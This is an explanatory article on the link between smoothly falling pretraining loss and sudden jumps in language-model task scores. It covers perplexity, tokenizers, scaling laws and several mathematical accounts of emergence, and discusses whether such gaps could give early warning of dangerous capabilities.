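# Smooth pretraining loss and sudden task gains as a warning signal for AI

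## What pretraining loss and task scores measure

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. During pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever actually came next gets a higher probability. Its predictions improve with more parameters, text and computation ("compute"), so regularly that developers can forecast the gain before paying for it.

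Skill at particular tasks improves less smoothly. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 in a range of sizes, and the average error at predicting text fell along a smooth curve as the models got larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported that the score on a test of short sums stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The error curve shows no corresponding change at that size.

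A sudden gain in arithmetic has little practical consequence, but the same pattern could matter more for other skills. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of models becoming able to find and exploit critical software flaws at one particular scale, which people would find harder to handle than a gradual improvement. The gap between the smooth loss curve and the jumpy score curve might help predict what a model is about to become able to do, or it might result from how people score the test. Much of the dispute depends on what the two curves measure.

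### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next token, over text that was not in its training data. For a test text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.50 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The last probability is low because chocolate is one of many things a person might like. The negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities are 2.303, 0.693 and 3.912. They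 add up to 6.908, and dividing by three gives a loss of 2.303.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{2.303} = 10$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced ten equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A drop of just 0.1 in loss lowers perplexity by almost 10%.

Loss also measures compression. An ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a token of probability $p$, so better predictions let text be stored in fewer bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well raw pretrained models compress the information in text. "Raw" means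 before post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a model into a usable assistant, so this loss doesn't measure what post-training adds.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure success at tasks, as Raschka points out, though he is fascinated by how well it tracks perceived performance. In principle, a model can do extremely badly on one and well on the other. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a correct token somewhere in the test text, but it can still be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

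### Tokenizers and test text

A loss figure means little unless you know the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "chocolate" in the same sentence into two tokens. If the model gives the whole string the same probability as before, the total loss is still 6.908, but it is now divided by four tokens. The loss per token drops to 1.727 and the perplexity drops from 10 to 5.6, even though the model predicts the sentence no better than before.

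The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. *Bits per byte* does this with the number of bytes $B$ that the text takes up in storage:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

The three predicted words, with the spaces before them, take up 22 bytes, and the result is 0.453 bits per byte with both tokenizers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte, along with perplexity per word or per byte, for comparing models that use different tokenizers.

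Measuring loss in bits per byte helps, but it does not make the comparison between tokenizers fully neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested the measure on models that had learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Such a model has a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and reduces the number of tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000, so some tokenizers have an advantage before training starts. They also compared trained models that shared one network design but used 85 different tokenizers, and found only weak correlations between bits per byte and task scores, from +0.02 to −0.30 on four benchmarks. The task scores of those models differed by little more than the noise between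 runs, so the result is a reason for caution when ranking nearly equal models, but much weaker evidence about models whose losses are far apart.

Loss also depends on the test text. Code and prose give different values, and a model trained on more code will do better on code without being better in general. Ivanov collected text from after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models he tested and computed perplexity on three mixtures: web text, code and miscellaneous data. The three mixtures agreed closely, but individual datasets did not always agree as well. Even on a fixed text, frequent strings can dominate the average. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well models fit different kinds of text, tries to address this by also scoring each vocabulary item separately. Rare skills have little effect on the average. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens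 falls from 2.3 to 0.1, the overall loss falls by 0.000022, which is too little to notice.

### The scaling law

In 2020 a team at OpenAI with Kaplan as first author trained a large suite of models and found that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, of the amount of training text and of compute, as the overview *Scaling laws* recounts. A common form of the law for compute $C$ is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

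where researchers fit $a$, $\alpha$ and $L_\infty$ to their training runs. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible term. No amount of compute will settle whether "I really like" continues with "chocolate" or "jazz", so the loss has a floor, the entropy of the text itself.

The exponent is small. *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question* puts the 2020 team's value for model size at about 0.076, so ten times the parameters cut the loss by about 16%. If the same exponent applied to compute, with a floor of 1.5 and a starting loss of 2.50, three successive tenfold increases would bring the loss to 2.34, 2.20 and 2.09. Each increase removes 16% of the remaining loss above the floor, so the steps shrink. Taking logarithms gives $\ln(L - L_\infty) = \ln a - \alpha \ln C$, which is a straight line when $\ln(L - L_\infty)$ is plotted against $\ln C$.

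In this debate, "smooth" means that multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion, so a line through small training runs also predicts the loss of a large one. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) describes this as predictable progress despite diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues cite loss curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude.

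A smooth scaling law can look broken for two reasons. First, if the raw loss is plotted without subtracting the floor, the line flattens as the loss approaches that floor. Lang, in *Leon Lang's Shortform*, suspects that this explains some reports of bending scaling laws. Second, the law relates loss to compute, which need not grow evenly over time. A bend in loss plotted by date, like the one Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found in OpenAI's published figures, therefore doesn't by itself show a departure from the law.

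### Strict and graded scores

The other curve in the puzzle comes from a downstream task, meaning one that people use to test a model, such as arithmetic or exam questions, as opposed to predicting text in general. A strict score gives credit only for a wholly correct answer. Exact match on a sum is strict, and so is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A graded score gives partial credit. Here are three imaginary models, each larger than the one before, on the problem 347 + 285:

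| Model | Answer | Exact match | Wrong digits | Probability of "632" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 518 | 0 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Medium | 622 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Large | 632 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

A chart of exact match shows no success for the first two models and success for the third. The last two columns show that the medium model had already made most of the improvement.

A graded score is not necessarily a better measure than an all-or-nothing one. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and CSET observes that a model that can almost perform a task is often not much more useful than one that can't perform it at all. Graded scores also depend on how errors are measured. If the correct answer is 632, counting wrong digits gives 633 and 932 the same score, though one is off by 1 and the other by 300. Scores based on probability have a less obvious flaw. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on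 a correct multiple-choice answer, measured in bits, into three parts: the loss from answering with one of the listed options at all, from picking the right one, and from spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part. A model that becomes more likely to reply in the expected format will therefore get a better graded score even if it is no better at choosing among the options. Anyone who wants to treat a rising graded score as the early stage of a skill has to rule this out.

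### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues named the sudden gains "emergent abilities". They define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". Taken literally, this would cover almost any improvement, and CSET notes that the definition includes neither suddenness nor surprise. Wei and colleagues add both elsewhere in the paper, where they write that performance stays near chance up to a threshold and then climbs well above chance, and that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from smaller models.

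Sharpness and unpredictability are separate claims. How sharp a gain looks depends on the score and the horizontal axis. On the usual logarithmic axis, a rise that takes a tenfold increase in compute can look sudden. Unpredictability depends on what a forecaster could have known. A sharp change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature, and a skill that grows slowly can still surprise people if nobody thought to test for it. Evidence that a jump disappears under a graded score is therefore relevant to sharpness, but it is relevant to unpredictability only if someone can use the graded score to predict where the strict score will rise.

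In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) hold that an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicists' sense. They prefer to ask whether a compact mechanism inside the network explains an ability, but they concede that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested for such a mechanism.

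### Three kinds of divergence

People who say that loss and ability "diverge" can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Score divergence* occurs when the graded score on a single task improves while the strict score stays flat. It appears in the small and medium models in the table, and Wei and colleagues found it on the six tasks they checked.

*Forecast divergence* is a gap between a model's actual task score and the score predicted from its pretraining loss. To make the prediction, researchers plot existing models' task scores against their pretraining loss, fit a loss-to-task curve, and read off the score at the new model's loss. If the predicted score is 40% and the model gets 65% or 15%, the forecast has failed.

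*Trend divergence* occurs when overall capability and pretraining loss change at clearly different rates across generations of models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Trend divergence can occur without a jump on any individual task.

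### What a warning signal has to show

A divergence is useful as an alarm only if it comes early enough. According to CSET, sudden jumps are dangerous because they may leave no time for countermeasures, which are slow to develop. After GPT-4's release, researchers took almost a year just to design and run trials of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Lead time can be measured in months or in added compute, and the conversion between them depends on how quickly a developer scales up. If a developer's training compute doubles every six months, a signal that appears at a tenth of the critical compute gives about 20 months' notice. If the developer's next model instead uses ten times the compute of the last, there is no intermediate model on which to test anything.

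The alarm must also miss few events and raise few false alarms, and it is easy to do well on one by neglecting the other. If ten of 100 tasks will show a jump in the next generation of models, an alarm that goes off for 30 tasks and catches six of the ten misses four jumps and raises 24 false alarms. A study that starts from known jumps and looks back for early signs can count the misses but not the false alarms, because it leaves out tasks where the signs appeared but no jump followed. No alarm of this kind can catch every jump because, as CSET puts it, "we can't predict capabilities that we didn't think to measure in the first place".

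Finally, someone outside the laboratory has to be able to see the data. Outsiders can measure loss themselves for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as Ivanov did for 19 of them, but for the leading closed models they depend on the developer. Kaplan acknowledges that laboratories rarely share this kind of data, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. It did publish its loss curve, but the test text comes from its own codebase, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does not include pretraining loss among the three things it proposes for the public to track, which are AI's share of AI research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute.

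## Mathematical models of smooth loss and sudden task gains

A model's loss and its task scores come from the same next-token probabilities, and theorists have proposed several explanations for how the loss can fall steadily while the scores jump. In some, an ability grows gradually, but strict scoring hides the growth until late. In others, the network acquires something abruptly, but averaging over a huge corpus hides the jump in the loss. Gradual growth would be better for early warning, because there would be something to measure before the ability becomes useful.

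### Compounding

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, derive a sudden gain from a smooth loss in a few lines. Suppose that the loss per token on a task's correct answers falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{-\beta},$$

with $c$ and $\beta$ positive. The model then gives each correct token a probability $p = e^{-\ell}$. If an answer has $L$ tokens, all of them have to be right, and errors are independent, then

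$$\text{strict score} \approx p^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}.$$

The expected number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, is a graded score for the same answers. For answers of ten tokens, the two scores compare as follows:

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Strict score | Expected passes on a 100-item test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 3 | 0.03 | 2.8 |
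| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 60 |

A 100-item test is too small to reliably detect a success rate of one in a thousand. The model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would have about a 90% chance of getting every item wrong, and a chart would then show its score as zero. At 0.7, the model makes 40% fewer token errors, but its strict score is still only 3%.

Sampling far more is one way around this. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models attempt the same question until they succeeded, up to about 100,000 times, and calculated the success rate as successes divided by attempts. Small models that seemed unable to do the tasks on ordinary tests had success rates of around $10^{-5}$, and these rose steadily with model size. With enough samples, even a strict score can therefore give early warning,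 though the method does not suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses would hide such small success rates.

The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Substituting the power law gives

$$p^L = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{N}{c\,L^{1/\beta}}\right)^{-\beta}\right],$$

so on a logarithmic axis a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without making it any steeper. Going from a 10% score to 90% always takes about $22^{1/\beta}$ times the parameters, which is 22 times for $\beta = 1$ and about 480 times for $\beta = 0.5$. Compounding therefore explains a long invisible stretch followed by a late rise. It does not explain a cliff, unless the loss on the task's own tokens falls faster than a power law.

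Under the power law, $\ln(-\ln(\text{success rate}))$ plotted against $\ln N$ is a straight line, but Hu and colleagues found several tasks where the line bent towards faster improvement. They rejected multi-step reasoning as the explanation and suggested that several circuits inside the network might be responsible.

The late rise matters even if it comes from compounding. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares it to an athlete whose jump height grows steadily with training, while their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar, because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. Until someone has solved such a task, people may not know how to split it into steps they could test separately. A developer might therefore predict the next model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

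### Are token errors independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that token errors are not independent. But when a model samples its output, the probability of a particular answer is still the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier tokens being right. This product isn't quite the success rate, as Hu and colleagues note, because a question can have several right answers and a tokenizer can often split the same answer in several ways. The larger error comes from using a single $p$ for every token and every question.

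Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with $p = 0.98$ per token, and half are hard, with $p = 0.5$. The average loss per token is the same as if $p$ were 0.7 on every question, and the formula gives a strict score of 3% for $p = 0.7$. The actual score is 41%, nearly all of it from the easy half. The score on a test of mixed difficulty therefore starts to rise early and climbs gradually, while the score on a test whose questions are all equally hard stays near zero for longer.

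Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, checked how accuracy depends on length, using eight tasks such as addition, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi, three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. A constant, independent error rate per token fitted poorly. They propose instead that small errors accumulate in attention, the mechanism by which the network picks out relevant earlier tokens, and that the answer goes wrong once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers: a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. With two such directions it reduces to

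$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)},$$

where $c$ is now the length of the task. If accuracy is 90% at length 10, this gives 99.99% at length 5 and 44% at length 20. Independent errors would give 95% and 81%. The formula fitted most of the data well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because that model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. It fitted once the prompt prescribed a method. The experiments vary the length of the task and not the size of the model, so they are good evidence against independence but don't trace how a strict score rises with scale.

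Tokens may also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes one error rate for a few key tokens and another for the rest, which are nearly certain given their context. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% error rate, the probability of a flawless text is about 0.004%. If only 90 of them carry that risk, it is 40%. The 9% share is based on work by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. Perplexity on those tokens alone correlated at −0.96 with task scores, while perplexity on the rest was almost uninformative. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

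When a model continues from its own output, each error also makes later errors more likely. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that perplexity tracks the average error per step almost perfectly but misses this accumulation. Exact match is unaffected because a single wrong token already makes the answer wrong, a case that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats explicitly. But a graded score that counts wrong tokens in generated answers is affected, since one early error can spoil the rest of the answer. Such a score may therefore improve later than the loss would suggest.

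Wei and colleagues objected more directly that sudden gains also occur on classification tasks, which require one choice rather than a long string, and that the quality of intermediate reasoning steps can jump too. Schaeffer and colleagues explain jumps on multiple-choice tasks differently, by pointing out that accuracy has a threshold. On a question with two options, if the probability of the right one rises from 0.40 to 0.48, 0.52 and then 0.60, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The score on the whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, and the threshold alone doesn't explain why they would.

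The evidence on intermediate steps is mixed. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) fitted a regression to 19 models, leaving out the best five, and predicted the scores of those five. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only for the last step, which in one part of the benchmark was a simple division. Accumulated error is a plausible explanation, but this evidence comes from only five models on one benchmark. The next section covers Schaeffer and colleagues' tests of their account on real models and published benchmarks.

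### Dilution

So far the loss in question has been the loss on a task's own answers. The curve that laboratories usually plot is an average over all kinds of text. If a share $f$ of the tokens depends on some skill, and the loss on those tokens falls by $\Delta\ell$, the average falls by

$$\Delta L = f\,\Delta\ell.$$

In the previous section's example, the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000. When the model's probability for the right token rose from 10% to 90%, the average loss fell by only 0.000022. On that section's illustrative scaling curve, which started at a loss of 2.50, about 0.03% more compute would lower the loss by the same amount. The skill would have to affect one token in 220 to lower the average loss by 0.01.

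A model could therefore learn almost any single skill abruptly while its average loss stays smooth. Dilution doesn't show whether the learning is abrupt, but it is a reason to measure the loss on the relevant tokens separately, which is easy for anyone who knows in advance which tokens those are.

### The quantization model

If one abrupt gain is invisible in the average, thousands of them might together produce the entire smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, work this out. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful quanta first. They also assume that the share of predictions that need the $k$-th quantum follows a power law,

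$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where the constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by $\Delta$ on the predictions that need it. A network with the first $n$ quanta still pays $\Delta$ wherever it needs a later one, so its loss is

$$L_n = L_\infty + \Delta\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; L_\infty + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

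If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$, so loss follows a power law in model size. The exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, because a network needs a minimum number of examples of each quantum to learn it.

To show that sudden gains on many subtasks can average out to a smooth loss curve, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

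The theory fits real language less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, and found an exponent of 0.083. (With that value, the thousandth quantum would matter for only one prediction in about 22,000.) On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that predicting those tokens draws on many quanta, but concede that smooth underlying learning might be a simpler explanation. With only one training run per size, some of the sharp drops could also be noise. They then grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model seemed to predict them. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is weak support for the theory.

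*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The model also treats quanta as unrelated, although some skills probably build on others. Experiments on the order in which skills appear, such as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), address this question.

The model is useful for forecasting because it relates the date of a jump to how often the training text requires the skill. With $\alpha = 0.083$, a skill required a tenth as often should appear in a model with about 8.4 times as many parameters. Forecasters would have to estimate that frequency for a skill that no model yet has, which is hard. Even a good estimate would give only a rough date, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the moment of emergence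 varies randomly between training runs.

### Skill composition

Many worrying abilities combine several skills. Finding a software flaw, for example, takes knowledge of a programming language, of the system and of past attacks. If a task needs four skills and a model applies each correctly half the time, the model succeeds about 6% of the time. At 90% per skill, it succeeds 66% of the time. Errors compound across skills as they do across tokens. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa and Lubana, 2023) observed this in image generators trained on synthetic data. Performance on combinations of concepts rose suddenly because it depended on the product of performances on the parts. Combinations of rarer concepts took considerably longer to learn.

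Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, connect combinations of skills to the scaling law. They model each piece of text as requiring a random handful of skills, and they test understanding with multiple-choice questions about the text. Their main assumption is that the loss on these questions closely tracks the excess loss, the part above the irreducible floor. Because skills and texts are linked at random, they can show that most skills must have an error rate not far above the average, however a given number of mistakes is distributed across skills.

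The argument for pairs of skills joins texts in pairs and counts a mistake in either text as a mistake in the pair. The error rate at most doubles, and each joined text contains random pairs of skills. So if the excess loss halves, the guarantee that held for single skills also holds for pairs. Under the paper's scaling law, ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the excess loss. A second tenfold increase in both extends the guarantee to sets of four. Since compute grows with the product of parameters and data, each step requires about a hundred times as much compute.

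With 10,000 basic skills there are about 50 million pairs and over 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for the training text to cover. A model competent at even a tenth of those sets must therefore handle combinations it has never seen. The theory does not imply that the change is sudden, though. Arora and Goyal prefer the phrase "slow emergence", and their results are lower bounds, so a model may learn a combination earlier than the calculation suggests. The results also can't predict how fast the loss falls within a particular field such as mathematics or coding, which someone worried about a particular ability would need to know.

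### Percolation

Random graphs can produce real thresholds. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points and adds a link where a model can combine two of them. In a large random graph with an average of $d$ links per point, the share $\gamma$ of points in the largest connected cluster solves

$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-d\gamma}.$$

The share is practically zero up to $d = 1$, then rises to 18% at 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. A slow increase in links therefore produces a fast increase in the skills a model can chain together. Performance on a task that needs skills of several levels averages over several such curves, so it rises more smoothly.

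Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, looked for a threshold of this type in a trained network. They invented a language with a grammar, 900 entities, 18,000 properties and rules about which properties suit which entities. Training sentences showed only some of the valid entity-property pairs. A network that has read that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks can infer that a lawyer may be stoic, because a chain of known pairs connects the two. According to percolation theory, such chains span a whole class of $E$ entities and $K$ properties once about $\sqrt{EK}$ pairs are known. A class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

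The network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching verbs with subjects and objects rose suddenly from almost zero to perfect, and the loss on each kind of task dropped suddenly. The drop looked smoother in the total loss, as dilution would predict. Soon afterwards, the network also improved suddenly at unscrambling sentences, on both graded and strict scores. There was some early warning in the graded score, since the share of correctly placed words had started to rise when the network learned the grammar.

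Lubana and colleagues then varied the number of properties to test whether the theory could predict when the later transition occurs, at which the network generalizes to unseen pairs. It could for the rules themselves. The number of steps grew with the square root of the number of properties, so four times the properties took twice as many steps. For unscrambling, the exponent was 1.5 where the theory suggested 0.5, and it rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for this. A benchmark would normally test something like unscrambling, so the theory failed for the ability that a forecaster would be watching.

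### Lower loss without higher accuracy

All these models assume that a better predictor gives more right answers. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that this assumption can fail. Their test case is copying a string of zeros and ones, with the model always choosing the more probable bit.

The proof starts from a model that copies some endless string correctly and confidently, however much of it the prompt contains. An earlier theorem about transformers, the type of network behind current language models, shows that flipping one bit in a long enough prompt hardly changes the output probabilities, provided the network encodes positions in one of the usual ways. The model therefore reproduces the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. This error adds a large but limited loss on one bit, so its contribution to the average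 loss shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. If the model's confidence in the original string approaches certainty, its average loss on the altered string, which it copies wrongly, approaches zero too.

In a hypothetical example, two models each copy 1,000 bits. The first gives a probability of 0.999 to every correct bit except one, which gets 0.001, so its copy contains an error although its average loss is only 0.008. The second gives every correct bit 0.98 and makes a perfect copy, with an average loss of 0.020, two and a half times as high.

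Averaging is not the only culprit. For a yes-or-no task on which a model has accuracy $A$ and always puts probability $q$ on its chosen answer, the loss is

$$-A\ln q - (1-A)\ln(1-q).$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with $q = 0.7$ has a loss of 0.53. One that is right 85% of the time with $q = 0.99$ has a higher loss, 0.70, because it is so confident when it is wrong. The second model would need an accuracy of nearly 89% to match the first model's loss. A graded score based on probability can therefore get worse while a strict score gets better, which is the reverse of what compounding predicts.

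How often this happens depends on the test data. Veličković and colleagues trained a network to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contain an odd number of ones, and saved it every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss almost always meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate saved version had one of the worst losses. The proof shows only that some failing string exists at every large enough length, not how common such strings are. It gives little reason to distrust loss on text like the training data, but more reason to distrust it as a guide to unfamiliar tasks.

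### Predictions compared

The five accounts differ in what an observer would see before a jump:

| Model | Does a graded score move first? | Does the loss show anything? | Can the jump be dated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Yes, long before the strict score | A smooth fall on the task's own answers | Yes, if the loss on those answers follows a known curve |
| Dilution | No prediction | A change on the relevant tokens, almost none in the average | Not from the average loss |
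| Quantization | Not if the task needs one quantum; yes if it needs many that arrive at different scales | A power law made of many tiny drops | Roughly, from how often the training text needs the skill |
| Skill composition | Yes, on the component skills | A steady fall in excess loss; each halving doubles the number of skills a model can combine | Only a latest date, relative to competence at single skills |
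| Percolation | Partly; near the threshold, graded and strict scores rise together | Sudden drops on particular tasks, smoother in the total | For the underlying rules of an artificial language, but not for the tasks that depend on them |

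## Re-scored benchmark results and the claim that jumps are artifacts

### The jumps recorded in 2022

The debate over sudden gains began with test scores that Wei and colleagues collected for five families of language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, and LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM from Google and DeepMind. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples and the model had to answer a new one. For each task, they noted the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), at which a family first scored clearly above chance. These are some of their examples:

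| Task | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
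| Word in Context, telling apart the senses of a word | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The figures are rough because each family came in only a few sizes. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter one, so an ability that first appears in the largest model could have emerged at any amount of compute between the two.

The thresholds also differ between model families, so a compute threshold measured on one family is a poor guide to another. On one test of short sums, GPT-3 began scoring above zero at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and LaMDA at about 10²³. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models, trained with more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in network design might explain PaLM's advantage.

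A flat curve can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context task, even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause. PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had suggested, using about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the small models were learning anything about the tasks they failed. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped, they plotted the loss on the correct answers beside the strict score. On all six, the loss was already falling among models of up to 27 billion parameters, whose strict scores were still near chance. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at the size where the strict score jumped, forming an "elbow" that a simple power law does not have.

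The three multiple-choice tasks offer weaker evidence of an early signal. Loss fell with model size on both the correct and the wrong options, because larger models assigned fewer extremely low probabilities. The two losses diverged only at about the model size where accuracy rose. Much of the early fall in loss may therefore have been unrelated to telling right answers from wrong ones.

### BIG-Bench's measure of breakthroughs

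People can disagree about whether a curve jumps, so the BIG-Bench team defined two numbers, *breakthroughness* and *linearity*. Take the scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of a model family in order of size, and let $I$ be the gap between the best and worst score, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to the smaller model. Then

$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

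One huge step greatly increases the mean of the squared steps but hardly affects the median, so a jump gives high breakthroughness and low linearity. Here are three imaginary families of four models, the second of them an example from Berti and colleagues:

| Scores (%) | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 33, 62, 90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 5, 5.5, 6, 90 | 170 | 1.8 |

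The second and third families both end with a jump of at least 70 points, but their breakthroughness differs by a factor of 20. The measure divides by the typical step, so it depends as much on how flat the curve was before the jump as on the jump itself. It also needs scores from both sides of the jump, so it can catalogue past jumps but not forecast new ones.

According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench team found high breakthroughness on tasks such as detecting figures of speech and identifying chemical elements. The team also noticed that the leaps disappeared under scores that gave partial credit, so the suspicion that scoring creates the jumps dates back to the work that catalogued them.

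### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues developed this suspicion into an argument in their 2023 paper. It has four premises:

1. As a model family grows, its loss per token falls smoothly, so the probability of each correct token rises smoothly.
2. The usual strict scores distort this rise, exact match through compounding and multiple-choice accuracy through its threshold.
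3. A test with few questions cannot register a very low success rate, so small models seem to have no ability at all.
4. Researchers test few large models, so a steep but continuous stretch of the curve can look like a single step.

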